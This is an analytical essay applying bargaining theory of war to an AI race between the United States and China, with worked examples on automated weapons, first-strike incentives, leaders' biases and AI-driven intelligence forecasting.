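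House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly told reporters that losing the American edge over China "would be a national security threat", though he accepted the need for some safety measures. An opinion article in Common Dreams that strongly opposes the policy traces the idea to 2025. In July of that year, David Sacks, who coordinated the government's AI Action Plan, argued that the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. An executive order in November described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task to the Manhattan Project.

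Most of these statements are about rank. Only one country can be the leading military power, but it may be far ahead or barely ahead, and the country in second place may still be safe. Johnson's "edge" is a matter of degree, so governments can bargain over it. Even Trump did not specify in his slogan what the winner would gain. He made the remark shortly before a planned meeting with Xi Jinping, where the two were likely to discuss AI, according to Republic World.

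Politicians also have reasons to exaggerate. A president who wants to fend off regulation will find it useful to say that everything depends on speed, whether or not he believes it, and Chinese officials can't tell whether he does. If they take him at his word, they should expect Washington to rush no matter what China does. In the RAND model, their best reply is then to rush too, even if they would have been content to come second.

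## Cheaper fighting and the advantage of striking first

Most examples so far set each side's cost of war at 0.1 of the stake. Machines that fight in place of soldiers could greatly lower these costs, which would narrow the bargaining range because its width is cA + cB.

A smaller range does not cause a war by itself. Even if war costs each side only 0.02, two governments that know this, and expect the balance of power to stay the same, should settle. The danger is that any other obstacle to a settlement can now be much smaller and still lead to war:

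| War becomes possible when | Costs of 0.1 each | Costs of 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|
| the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| A's estimate of the chance that B is weak is above | 40% | 12% |
| B's chance of winning is about to rise for good by more than | 20 points | 4 points |

The second row uses the earlier example, in which A would beat a weak B with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.4. The third assumes that both states are very patient and that each bears its cost of war whether it wins or loses. The threshold is then cA + cB, slightly lower than when war destroys part of the prize. In the second row's example, suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is weak. When the costs of war are high, A makes the safe demand and there is no war. When they are low, A makes the risky demand and war comes with probability 0.7, though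 it destroys only a fifth as much as a high-cost war would.

If A's chance of winning is 0.6 and only A's costs fall to 0.02, the range runs from 0.58 to 0.7. If A was content with 0.55, it can now credibly threaten to fight for more, and B has to give up at least 0.03 more to keep the peace. B also loses leverage, because, as Slantchev points out, even a state certain to lose has some bargaining power if it can impose losses on the winner. If A is sure to win but would lose 0.1 by fighting, B may be able to keep as much as 0.1 of the province. If A can send machines and lose only 0.02, B can keep no more than 0.02, unless it finds another way to hurt A.

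### Which costs would fall?

A government that sends machines instead of people loses fewer soldiers, and it may also face less blame at home and save money. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), a study of crises, gives the price of a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane as $17 million and that of a Predator drone with similar abilities as just over $4 million.

Replacing soldiers with machines doesn't protect the government's cities and bases from retaliation, or stop a losing enemy from escalating. Suppose a war would cost A 0.05 in soldiers and equipment and carry a 1% risk of a nuclear exchange that A considers 20 times as bad as losing the whole stake. The nuclear risk adds 0.2, for a total cost of 0.25. Replacing every soldier with a machine would save at most 0.05. If the machines also raised the nuclear risk from 1% to 1.25%, A would save nothing. Cheap machines should therefore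 matter most in disputes that both governments expect to stay small.

The RAND doctoral dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the attacker's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would give America's rivals only a marginally stronger incentive to use force. The dissertation recommends that the United States deter them by improving its own chance of winning and making it cheaper to mobilise, rather than by trying to make fighting cheaper.

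In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) expects cheaper fighting to make conflicts more frequent but less decisive. A battle between robots would show whose robots were better, but little about how much each society was willing to suffer. He contrasts this with a *Star Trek* episode in which two planets fight by computer simulation, and citizens whom the computer counts as dead report to be killed. That war reveals how much each side will bear, but nothing about its real military strength.

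If two governments disagree about resolve, a robot battle may not settle the disagreement. The loser might build more robots or attack people, since human losses put more pressure on the other side. Gartzke therefore expects automation to weaken the inhibitions against targeting civilians. This would raise the human toll of war again, with more of the harm falling on civilians. He is arguing from theory, since nobody has yet fought a war without human combatants.

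### Are cheap threats believable?

Cheaper fighting could also affect how states judge each other's threats. If only costly signals are convincing, sending a drone shows much less resolve than sending 10,000 troops.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees. Zegart (2014) suggested that cheap signals might coerce an enemy more effectively than "boots on the ground". For *Cheap fights, credible threats*, she surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that they thought costly signals less credible than the theory assumes. She argues that drones change the relative costs of war, that a state can sustain a drone campaign for a long time, and that the certainty of precise punishment may wear down its enemy.

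The bargaining model supports part of her argument. A's threat to fight is credible if p − cA is greater than what A already has, so lowering cA makes the threat more credible. The enemy no longer has to wonder whether A's public will tire of the casualties. But the threatened harm must also be great enough to make the enemy give way, and a government that can tolerate drone strikes may believe the threat and still refuse. The officers were also giving their own opinions, and their governments might act differently under attack.

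### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg tested whether the presence of a crew explains this kind of difference. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing American military planners. In the scenario, a fictional country had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

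| | Drone shot down | Crewed aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 4 | 3 |
| Teams that recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Teams that expressed a desire to punish the enemy | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator", one officer said. They wanted to discourage further attacks, but most thought an air strike would escalate the crisis too far. Two of the three teams that lost a crew also wanted to send forces across the border to recover the bodies.

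Only seven teams took part, but all three that had lost a crew chose strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing strikes would be those three was 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident, with possible responses ranging from doing nothing to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot was rescued or captured alive.

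In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. President Trump explained, "We had nobody in the drone." When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force.

Cheap drones can make restraint easier, because a government can lose one without feeling that it has to retaliate. That gives it a way out of a crisis that it might not have after losing a crew. However, its rival may be more willing to shoot at drones for the same reason, as Lin-Greenberg found in another war game. Whether drones are safer overall depends on how often each kind of aircraft is shot down and how often that starts a wider conflict, and nobody has measured these rates. For example, if crewed flights led to two shootdowns a year, each with a 10% chance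 of starting a wider conflict, and drone flights led to ten, each with a 1% chance, drones would still be safer. If the chance for each drone shootdown were 3%, drones would be more dangerous.

Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a state loses many drones, especially if it has few to begin with. His experiments also concerned remotely piloted aircraft, and people had time to discuss what to do next. An autonomous weapon that returned fire within seconds would leave no time for that discussion. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports the fear that such speed could cause unintended escalation, but argues that researchers have done little to test claims that AI is destabilising.

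### What the public will accept

Political blame could limit the use of autonomous weapons, but public opposition to them seems to depend on whether other countries are building them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons for military conflicts and 39% supported it. Their opinions changed when pollsters asked them to suppose another country was developing such weapons. A president who wants to build them can therefore reduce the blame by pointing to China, and Chinese leaders could point to the United States in the same way.

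Willingness to start a war with such weapons is a separate question from willingness to build them, and most experiments on it have used American respondents. Lin-Greenberg lists *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* among studies that found Americans more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which tests opinion in several countries, warns that earlier experiments often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated support. In the RAND dissertation's survey of Russians, robotic weapons had no significant effect on support for a military intervention, and moral arguments had the most influence.

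Autonomy may also create new kinds of blame. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, study how much Americans blame a drone's operator when a mistake kills civilians, whether they trust the system, and whether they support using force. A government that uses autonomous weapons to protect its soldiers could still face public anger over the people those weapons kill.

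### The first-strike condition

In the examples so far, A had the same chance of winning whoever attacked first. Now let pf be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and ps its lower chance if B does.

A can always choose to attack, so it will keep to a settlement only if its share x is greater than pf − cA. B will keep to it only if 1 − x is greater than 1 − ps − cB, which means that x must be below ps + cB. A stable settlement must therefore satisfy

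pf − cA < x < ps + cB.

No such settlement exists when

pf − ps > cA + cB.

The left side is how much A's chance of winning improves if it strikes first instead of second. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.55 if it struck second. The bargaining range then runs from 0.55 to 0.65, half its usual width. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.45, A needs more than 0.65, but B will not let A have more than 0.55. Both would still prefer a 60–40 split to a war they started at the same moment, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. If war costs each side only 0.02, a first-strike advantage of just over 4 percentage points makes every settlement unstable.

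Fearon distinguishes a first-strike advantage from two other things people may mean by an offensive advantage. If attacking is cheaper than defending, the bargaining range narrows but there is no commitment problem. If a new technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, war becomes riskier for both sides, and states that care most about survival may become more cautious. An AI system that would either bring quick victory or fail completely might have this effect.

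Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to rule out every settlement. Even in July 1914, European leaders, who greatly overestimated the benefits of attacking first, did not worry about a first-strike advantage until late in the crisis. They had lived at peace with the same weapons for years, and striking first also had political disadvantages. Fearon thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other problems, such as private information, harder to solve.

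A smaller advantage from striking first can still cause war if each government fears that the other might attack anyway. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. Suppose each government thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will attack no matter what, and would lose 0.5 of the stake more if caught by surprise than if both attacked at once. A government that isn't certain to attack would rather have peace, but it will attack if its own loss from attacking, which its rival cannot see, is less than 0.5 times the chance that its rival attacks.

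If those costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a few governments with very low costs attack out of fear. That raises the chance of an attack to about 7%, which frightens a few more into attacking, and the chance levels off at around 10%. If the costs lie between 0 and only 0.4, the process continues until every government attacks, including those that wanted peace. Talking can sometimes help, but in general only a binding treaty removes the danger.

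### Would AI favour the attacker?

A cyberattack looks like the ideal first strike, because it could disable an enemy's sensors and communications just before the missiles arrive. Fast targeting could also help the attacker destroy aircraft and launchers before they move. But in his chapter of the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues, Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence once more than one state had it. An army has to cross open ground to take territory, and better surveillance and targeting would make it easier to hit. Defenders could also use smarter, remotely controlled mines.

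Fearon also expects cyberattacks to make governments less confident about any complicated operation, because an attacker cannot be sure that the enemy hasn't already penetrated the attacker's systems. When something fails, the attacker may not know whether a hacker or a fault caused it. If both sides have this problem, Fearon thinks it could make war slightly less likely.

Suppose two equally strong states each plan to open a war with a cyberattack. Whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.7 if the cyberattack works and 0.45 if it doesn't, and war costs each side 0.1 of the value at stake. If each is 90% confident that its cyberattack would work, it puts its chance of winning at 0.675 if it strikes first and 0.325 if the other does. No stable settlement exists because the difference, 0.35, exceeds the combined cost of war, 0.2. If each is only 50% confident, the chances are 0.575 and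 0.425, and they can settle because the difference is 0.15.

The effect depends on governments recognising how little they know, and officials who have spent years preparing a cyberattack may be too confident that it will work. The attack may also stop working if the enemy repairs the flaw it exploits, so a government might feel pressure to use it early in a crisis.

The uncertainty would not restrain a state with the one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare that Fearon imagines, because that state could be sure of its own systems. American forces in the western Pacific are also vulnerable to fast targeting. But Fearon thinks submarines, bombers and mobile launchers could make conventional missile forces much harder to destroy if the defender has time to adapt.

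A defender can use AI for this purpose too. Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advise the American military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command (letting junior officers decide how to carry out their orders) and cyber resilience. An enemy gains less by striking first if it wastes missiles on decoys, or if units can fight on after losing contact with headquarters. These measures raise ps, which widens the range. A government that uses AI mainly to strike faster raises pf and narrows the range, even if it intends only to deter.

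### When peace costs more than war

States often have to arm heavily to preserve peace, an expense the basic model leaves out. Andrew Coe argues that war can be rational when arming costs more than fighting. Mao's decision to enter the Korean War may be an example, since Slantchev explains it partly by the expense of guarding a long border.

Suppose states A and B divide something worth 1 every year, and each values each year at 95% of the year before. All the years together are worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. A war would reduce that total by 3 and leave the loser disarmed. Neither state would need to arm afterwards, so 17 would remain. If they must spend a total of m a year on arms to keep the peace, peace leaves them 20 × (1 − m). Together, they are better off at peace only if m is below 0.15.

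If the two states have to spend 0.2 a year on arms, peace leaves only 16, and no division of that gives both as much as they expect from war. This is true even if they know everything about each other, the balance of power is steady and neither gains by striking first. Cheaper fighting makes the problem worse. If war costs a total of 1 instead of 3, they can spend no more than 0.05 a year on arms before war becomes the better choice. They would do best to disarm together, so the underlying problem is still that neither can trust the other to do it.

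A long AI arms race could create such a burden, but spending on military AI is still far too small to do so. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the American defence budget. That budget is about 3% of national income, so military AI takes about 0.03% of national income. Even if the stake were worth only 1% of American national income a year and China spent as much as the United States, the two together would be spending 6% of the stake's value. Companies spend far more on data centres, but most of that spending is not a cost of keeping the peace, because they expect to profit from the data centres.

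The total would be much larger if AI forced both countries to rebuild their nuclear forces, bury their data centres and buy missile defences. The missile defence system that Winter-Levy described would alone cost the United States $3.5 trillion, or about $175 billion a year for 20 years. A yearly risk of a nuclear accident is also a cost of peace.

But war is the cheaper choice only if it ends the need to arm. The 2003 invasion of Iraq ended the American air patrols that had contained Saddam Hussein, although the occupation cost far more than the patrols. Bombing China's data centres would not disarm China, which could rebuild them and would probably arm faster. The United States would then have to pay for both the war and the arms race.

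## How leaders' psychology and domestic politics change the account

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that leaders judge the evidence correctly and that each state acts like one person who bears all the costs of a war. Neither assumption is realistic. Leaders' errors and selfish motives matter to the theory if they push governments in a predictable direction.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

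The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they already have. *Loss aversion* is the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain, often about twice as much. If a settlement moves 0.1 of the province from a declining state, A, to a rising state, B, A may feel that it has lost 0.2, while B feels that it has gained only 0.1. A will then resist concessions that it would make in the model.

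Loss aversion doesn't always favour war, since deaths and destruction are losses too. A bigger problem is that people take risks to escape a certain loss. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% preferred the certain 3,000.

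A declining state may face a similar choice. Suppose A will lose 0.3 of the stake to B's AI programme if it does nothing. If A attacks, it has a 20% chance of losing nothing and an 80% chance of losing 0.4, including the damage from retaliation. The expected loss from attacking is 0.32, so A should accept its decline. A leader who chose like most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants would attack. That choice violates Fearon's assumption that leaders do not enjoy gambling with the fate of the state, an assumption that matters most when power is shifting, as it is here.

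Whether leaders see a shift in power as a loss depends on their reference point. If American officials think of their country's lead in AI as normal, equality with China would feel like a loss. Chinese officials might compare their position with the one they had before October 2022, when Washington sharply restricted chip exports. Both governments could then believe they were losing, and both might take risks to recover what they thought was theirs.

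### Overconfidence

Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested the link between confidence and aggression in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). About 200 people played the leaders of imaginary countries disputing newly discovered diamonds on their border. They could spend money on their armies, negotiate or attack. Before the game, each player predicted their rank among the 200, with 1 as the best.

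Had the players predicted their ranks accurately, their average prediction would have been about 100, with lower numbers meaning a better rank. Players who later launched an unprovoked attack had ranked themselves at about 60 on average, and those who didn't had ranked themselves at about 75. Players with higher expectations tended to perform worse. The experiment did not make some players more confident at random, so aggressive people may have been more confident to begin with. Players who lost also did not have to answer for any deaths.

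Officials are also overconfident, though they have more reason to be careful. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Respondents estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they put the chance at 90%, the statement was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

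Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but over 280 such pairs of questions, they added up to 110%.

In the bargaining model, this bias inflates each side's estimate of its own chance of winning. If American and Chinese officials were equally biased about winning a war against each other, their estimates would add up to about 1.1. They could still reach a deal if war inflicted losses worth 0.1 of the stake on each side, but not if those losses were only 0.02. The survey asked about facts rather than the odds of victory, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that ordinary overconfidence becomes more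 dangerous as the expected losses from fighting shrink.

Overconfidence does more damage when a plan depends on several judgements. Suppose an attack on a rival's AI programme would cost 0.15 of the stake and would prevent a loss of 0.3 if the programme exists and the attack works. An official who is 90% sure of each point expects the attack to save 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24, so he recommends it. If he is right only 57% of the time on each point, the attack saves about 0.10 on average, which is less than it costs.

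The survey measured quick intuitions, and careful analysis may do better. Friedman reports that David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. He acknowledges that his results may not apply to countries such as China, which do not send officials to NATO's colleges. Some officials first read for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence. This improved their accuracy, but on average they still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

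Overconfidence may help leaders even if it leads to bad decisions. *Fortune Favours the Bold* presents a simulation in which overconfidence can be an advantage in war. A confident leader may seize opportunities that a cautious one misses, and may be better at frightening rivals. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) begin a later paper on confidence and aggression with President George W. Bush's words from 2006: "You can't fake it. You have to believe it." Leaders who convince themselves will bluff better, but they will also be slower to notice that they are wrong.

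### Hostile motives and suspicious offers

People are quick to assume that harm is deliberate. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of respondents said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped intentionally when the programme helped.

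A government can make the same mistake about a rival. The United States may restrict chip sales mainly to slow China's military, while Chinese officials conclude that the aim is to keep all of China poor. They may be right, but they would tend to reach that conclusion even if they were wrong.

In the model, this bias raises A's estimate of the chance that B will attack or exploit it. In the earlier example of the Hobbesian trap, mutual fear turned a 5% chance of an unprovoked attack into about a 10% chance of attack. If both governments wrongly put the chance of an unprovoked attack at 10%, and each knew that the other did too, the actual chance of attack would rise to about 14%.

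*Reactive devaluation* is the tendency to think less of an offer because a rival made it. Ifat Maoz and colleagues (2002) showed a peace plan written by Israeli negotiators to Israeli Jews, who liked it less when they thought the Palestinians had proposed it. Suppose A should accept anything above 0.5 of the stake and B offers 0.6. If A marks down any offer from B by a fifth, it will value this one at 0.48 and refuse. A might accept the same division if a mediator proposed it.

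A leader's advisers may not correct these errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on the tendency to see harm as intentional, risk-taking to avoid losses, and reactive devaluation. Groups were just as biased as individuals. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups that decided as equals, and diverse groups were about as biased as similar-minded ones. Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) quotes Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, as saying that the results challenge "the idea of groups as a panacea". A real cabinet has staff, intelligence reports and more time than a group in an experiment, but these results give no reason to assume that discussion alone will make it less hawkish.

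The biases affect different parts of the model:

| Bias | What it distorts | Effect on bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Each side's estimate of p | The two sides' minimum demands may exceed the whole stake |
| Risk-taking to avoid a loss | The value A puts on war compared with a certain decline | A attacks when it should concede |
| Seeing harm as intentional | A's estimate of the chance that B will attack or exploit it | A strikes out of fear |
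| Reactive devaluation | The value A puts on a share that B offers | A rejects deals inside the range |

### Leaders who gain more than they risk

A leader can also judge everything correctly and still choose a war that is bad for the country. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli measure this with *political bias*, the leader's share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country has at risk. A dictator who would take 30% of the gains and suffer 30% of the losses has a bias of 1 and counts as unbiased, however selfish he is. If he would suffer only 10% of the losses, his bias would be 3.

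In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning a war. War would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take 40 from the loser. Each country's expected gain is therefore 0.5 × 40 = 20, and its expected loss is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid war. A leader with a bias of 3 gives gains three times the weight of losses. He counts the expected gain as 60, so war looks 30 better than peace. He also triples the value of any payment he receives, because he keeps the same large share of it, so he will accept 10 to stay at peace.

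| Biases of the two leaders | What they want | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Neither wants war | Peace without payment |
| 1 and 3 | The first will pay up to 10, and the second demands at least 10 | Peace with a payment of 10 |
| 1.4 and 3 | The first will pay only 2, and the second demands at least 10 | War |
| 3 and 3 | Both want war | War |

In the third row, the leaders fight even though one would make concessions to avoid war, both know all the facts, and they can make a binding deal. They fight because no deal is better than war for both leaders, even though a bargaining range still exists for their countries.

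Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders will never fight if they can pay each other and the recipient can commit to peace. They suggest that this may help explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders are less biased than dictators. A democratic leader's bias may even be below 1 if he expects to lose office after a defeat.

There is some evidence that politicians respond to how much a war could hurt them personally. *No Kin In The Game* finds that during the twentieth century's conscription-era wars, members of the US Congress with draft-age sons were less likely to vote for conscription than those with daughters of the same age. Armies of machines would weaken this restraint because fewer politicians would have a child at risk.

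Voters may also want a biased leader. In the example, a country that chooses a leader with a bias of 3 receives 10 from an unbiased rival without fighting. But this is risky if the stakes can change. If the winner of a war could take 60 instead of 40, the hawkish leader would demand almost 17, and the rival would still give up only 10. A country might elect a hawk to get better terms on trade, then end up at war after AI raises the value of winning.

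### Fighting to stay in office

In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans argue that a leader who expects to lose an election and retire safely has little to gain from starting a war. But a leader who fears a coup or revolt, followed by prison, exile or death, may fight to save himself. Victory might keep him in power, and defeat would leave him little worse off than he already expected to be.

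Suppose a leader has a 20% chance of staying in office if there is peace. His country has a 40% chance of winning a war, and he would keep his job only if it won. War is worth 0.3 to the country (0.4 minus 0.1 for losses from fighting), so it would be better off accepting a peaceful share of 0.4. But the leader chooses war because it doubles his chance of staying in office. If he had a 70% chance of staying in office in peacetime, he would accept the deal.

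An American president, who can expect to leave office alive and free, has less reason to gamble than a dictator facing a coup. A Chinese leader might have more to fear from losing power, but Xi Jinping does not appear to be in immediate danger of it. AI could make leaders more willing to take risks abroad even if it had no effect on the military balance, for example if it put millions of people out of work and the resulting unrest threatened their governments' survival.

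### Who benefits from an AI threat?

Officials disagree about how powerful AI will become, so in the model they expect shifts in power of different sizes. Suppose B's AI will actually raise its chance of winning by 8 percentage points. If war destroys 10% of the stake, this is below the 11-point threshold for a preventive attack. Officials who dismiss AGI as science fiction might expect a rise of 2 points and do nothing, while those who think AI decides everything might expect 20 and attack by mistake.

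Leaders who dismiss military AI do not always make war less likely. If a rising state's leaders think their own AI programme has little military value, they will see no need to reassure a declining rival that is terrified of it. The rival may take their silence as a sign of bad intentions.

Companies have reasons to influence these beliefs. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies could not use copyrighted material. That would have been a serious security problem if true, but the rule OpenAI wanted would also save it money. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report, and Meta would benefit from both.

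Not every company gains by exaggerating the threat. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, has argued against export controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025. Companies that profit from an AI race would also suffer badly from a war over Taiwan, where their most advanced chips are made. Their lobbying is therefore more likely to cause war unintentionally, by persuading governments that a rival's progress is more dangerous than it is.

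A government agency can exaggerate a threat without lying, because officials whose job is to look for threats tend to find them. Friedman gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, when they were actually for ordinary rockets. He recommends that analysts estimate the chances of several explanations at once. An agency deciding whether a new Chinese data centre is part of a secret superintelligence project should also estimate the chance that it has an ordinary commercial use, such as online shopping.

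Leaders who know that their advisers have something to gain may stop listening to them. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the more an adviser's interests differ from a decision-maker's, the less the adviser can convey through claims that nobody can check. If every AI company keeps saying that China is about to win, a president learns little from the warning, even when it is true.

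In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only 9% wanted development to go as fast as possible with fewer rules. A president who agreed to limits with China might therefore face less public anger than talk of winning the AI race suggests. But opinion can change when people think about a rival, as it did in the poll on AI weapons, and a survey taken in calm times is a poor guide to how people would react in a crisis.

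### What the rationalist reply leaves out

A defender of bargaining theory can fit most of this into the model. Overconfidence changes the estimates of p, political bias changes whose costs count, and fear of losses changes how much a leader values each outcome. Jackson and Morelli do this for domestic politics, using perfectly rational leaders. Baliga and Sjöström assume in their survey that states are single actors who make no errors of perception, but they note that other researchers have relaxed each assumption. They add that the misperception models they have in mind do not yet include bargaining.

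This reply is reasonable, and the model still helps show how much a given error matters. But the model doesn't explain where the error comes from or why evidence fails to correct it. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), the political scientist David Lake tested the theory against the 2003 Iraq War and found these omissions serious.

Lake accepts that the theory identifies part of what went wrong. The United States feared that Iraq would become more dangerous, and Saddam Hussein could not credibly promise that it wouldn't. But Saddam was also trying to deter Iran and his opponents at home, which a two-player model leaves out. The model also treats each country as a single actor. It ends when one side wins, but most of the American costs came from trying to govern Iraq afterwards.

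In Fearon's account, governments make mistakes because their rivals hide the truth. Lake's most important criticism is that before the Iraq war both governments ignored evidence they already had or could easily have obtained. Saddam doubted that the Americans would march to Baghdad even as they assembled an army on his border. In Washington, the White House budget director suggested that the war might cost $50 billion to $60 billion, but by 2014 Congress had provided about $815 billion. Iraq had not concealed the cost of occupying it. General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told Congress before the invasion that the occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers, but the deputy defence secretary dismissed his estimate. Friedman similarly says that senior officials made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and relied on an intuition that Iraq would be easy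 to stabilise.

In the model's notation, Washington's estimate of cA was far too low. The model can represent this error, but the theory gives no reason to expect it, because a rational government would have looked for the information before spending so much. Lake concludes that bargaining theory needs a behavioural theory of how leaders form and revise their beliefs.

One war cannot show how often this happens, and other scholars interpret this one differently. Debs and Monteiro, for example, treat the invasion as a rational response to uncertainty about hidden weapons. Their account explains the fear of Iraq's weapons better than the neglect of the occupation, which had nothing to do with what Iraq was hiding. A government considering a strike on a rival's AI programme could make a similar mistake if it studied closely whether its missiles would destroy the data centres but hardly considered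 what the rival would do afterwards.

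## Whether AI intelligence and forecasting could remove uncertainty

Before the Iraq War, both governments neglected available evidence. AI might reduce such neglect because it can review far more reports, intercepted messages and satellite images than any staff of analysts. In the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues, Kreps describes AGI as a "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. In the bargaining model, the hope is that AI would lead both sides to the same estimate of p.

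The two sides wouldn't have to agree exactly. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 0.7 and B put its own at 0.65, which ruled out a settlement when war cost each side 0.1. Suppose A's true chance was 0.55. If AI forecasts halved both errors, the estimates would fall to 0.625 and 0.55. Their sum would be 1.175, just under the limit of 1.2, so a deal would be possible. If war cost each side only 0.02, the forecasts would have to remove almost 90% of the error.

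AI could remove uncertainty only if it has access to the facts that matter, both governments trust its methods, and neither can fool the other's system. Even then, if only one government has the better information, it may become more willing to risk a war.

### When better intelligence makes war more likely

Rough intelligence can sometimes prevent most wars. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, work through an example in which each side has an even chance of winning and war costs A 0.2. B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, C, and A doesn't know it. As long as C is above 0.2, A does best to demand 0.4 + C/2, and the probability of war is

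1/2 − 0.1/C.

If C is 0.5, A demands 0.65 and the risk of war is 30%. Suppose an AI system can show A whether B's cost is in the upper or lower half of the range. If it is in the upper half, A can demand 0.75 and B will always accept. If it is in the lower half, A demands only 0.525, and B fights 10% of the time. The overall risk of war falls to 5%, although A knows only which half of the range B's cost is in.

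Philip Arena and Scott Wolford's *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012) is a model of a state that can gather intelligence on its rival. In their model, better intelligence may either raise or lower the risk of war. The earlier example of a hidden breakthrough helps to explain why. There, A made the risky demand, which only a weak B would accept, once it was more than 40% sure that B was weak. Suppose an AI system now reports whether B is weak or strong, and is equally reliable in both cases:

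| How often the report is right | Risk of war if A was 30% sure that B was weak | Risk of war if A was 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 40% |
| 65% | about 25% | 40% |
| 80% | 14% | 8% |
| 95% | about 4% | 2% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, A would have made the safe demand without the report. A report that B is weak encourages A to demand more, and war follows whenever that report is wrong. In the last column, A would have risked the larger demand without the report, so a reliable warning that B is strong can lead A to make the safe demand instead. A report that is right 65% of the time is too unreliable to change A's decision.

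For a cautious state, the most dangerous system is therefore one that is barely reliable enough to act on. As AI intelligence improves, it could make war more likely at first and then less likely.

Accurate information about the future can also start a war by revealing a shift in power. In the earlier case, A attacks if it expects B's chance of winning to rise by more than about 11 percentage points. Suppose A thinks rises of 2 and 18 points are equally likely. The average is 10, so A stays at peace. If an AI system then establishes that the rise will be 18 points, A attacks. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007 because its intelligence service had discovered what the building was.

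The same discovery could prevent a war if A initially expected a larger rise. If the possible rises were 6 and 18 points, the average would be 12, and A would attack if it learned nothing more. If it learned that the true figure was 6, it would not attack.

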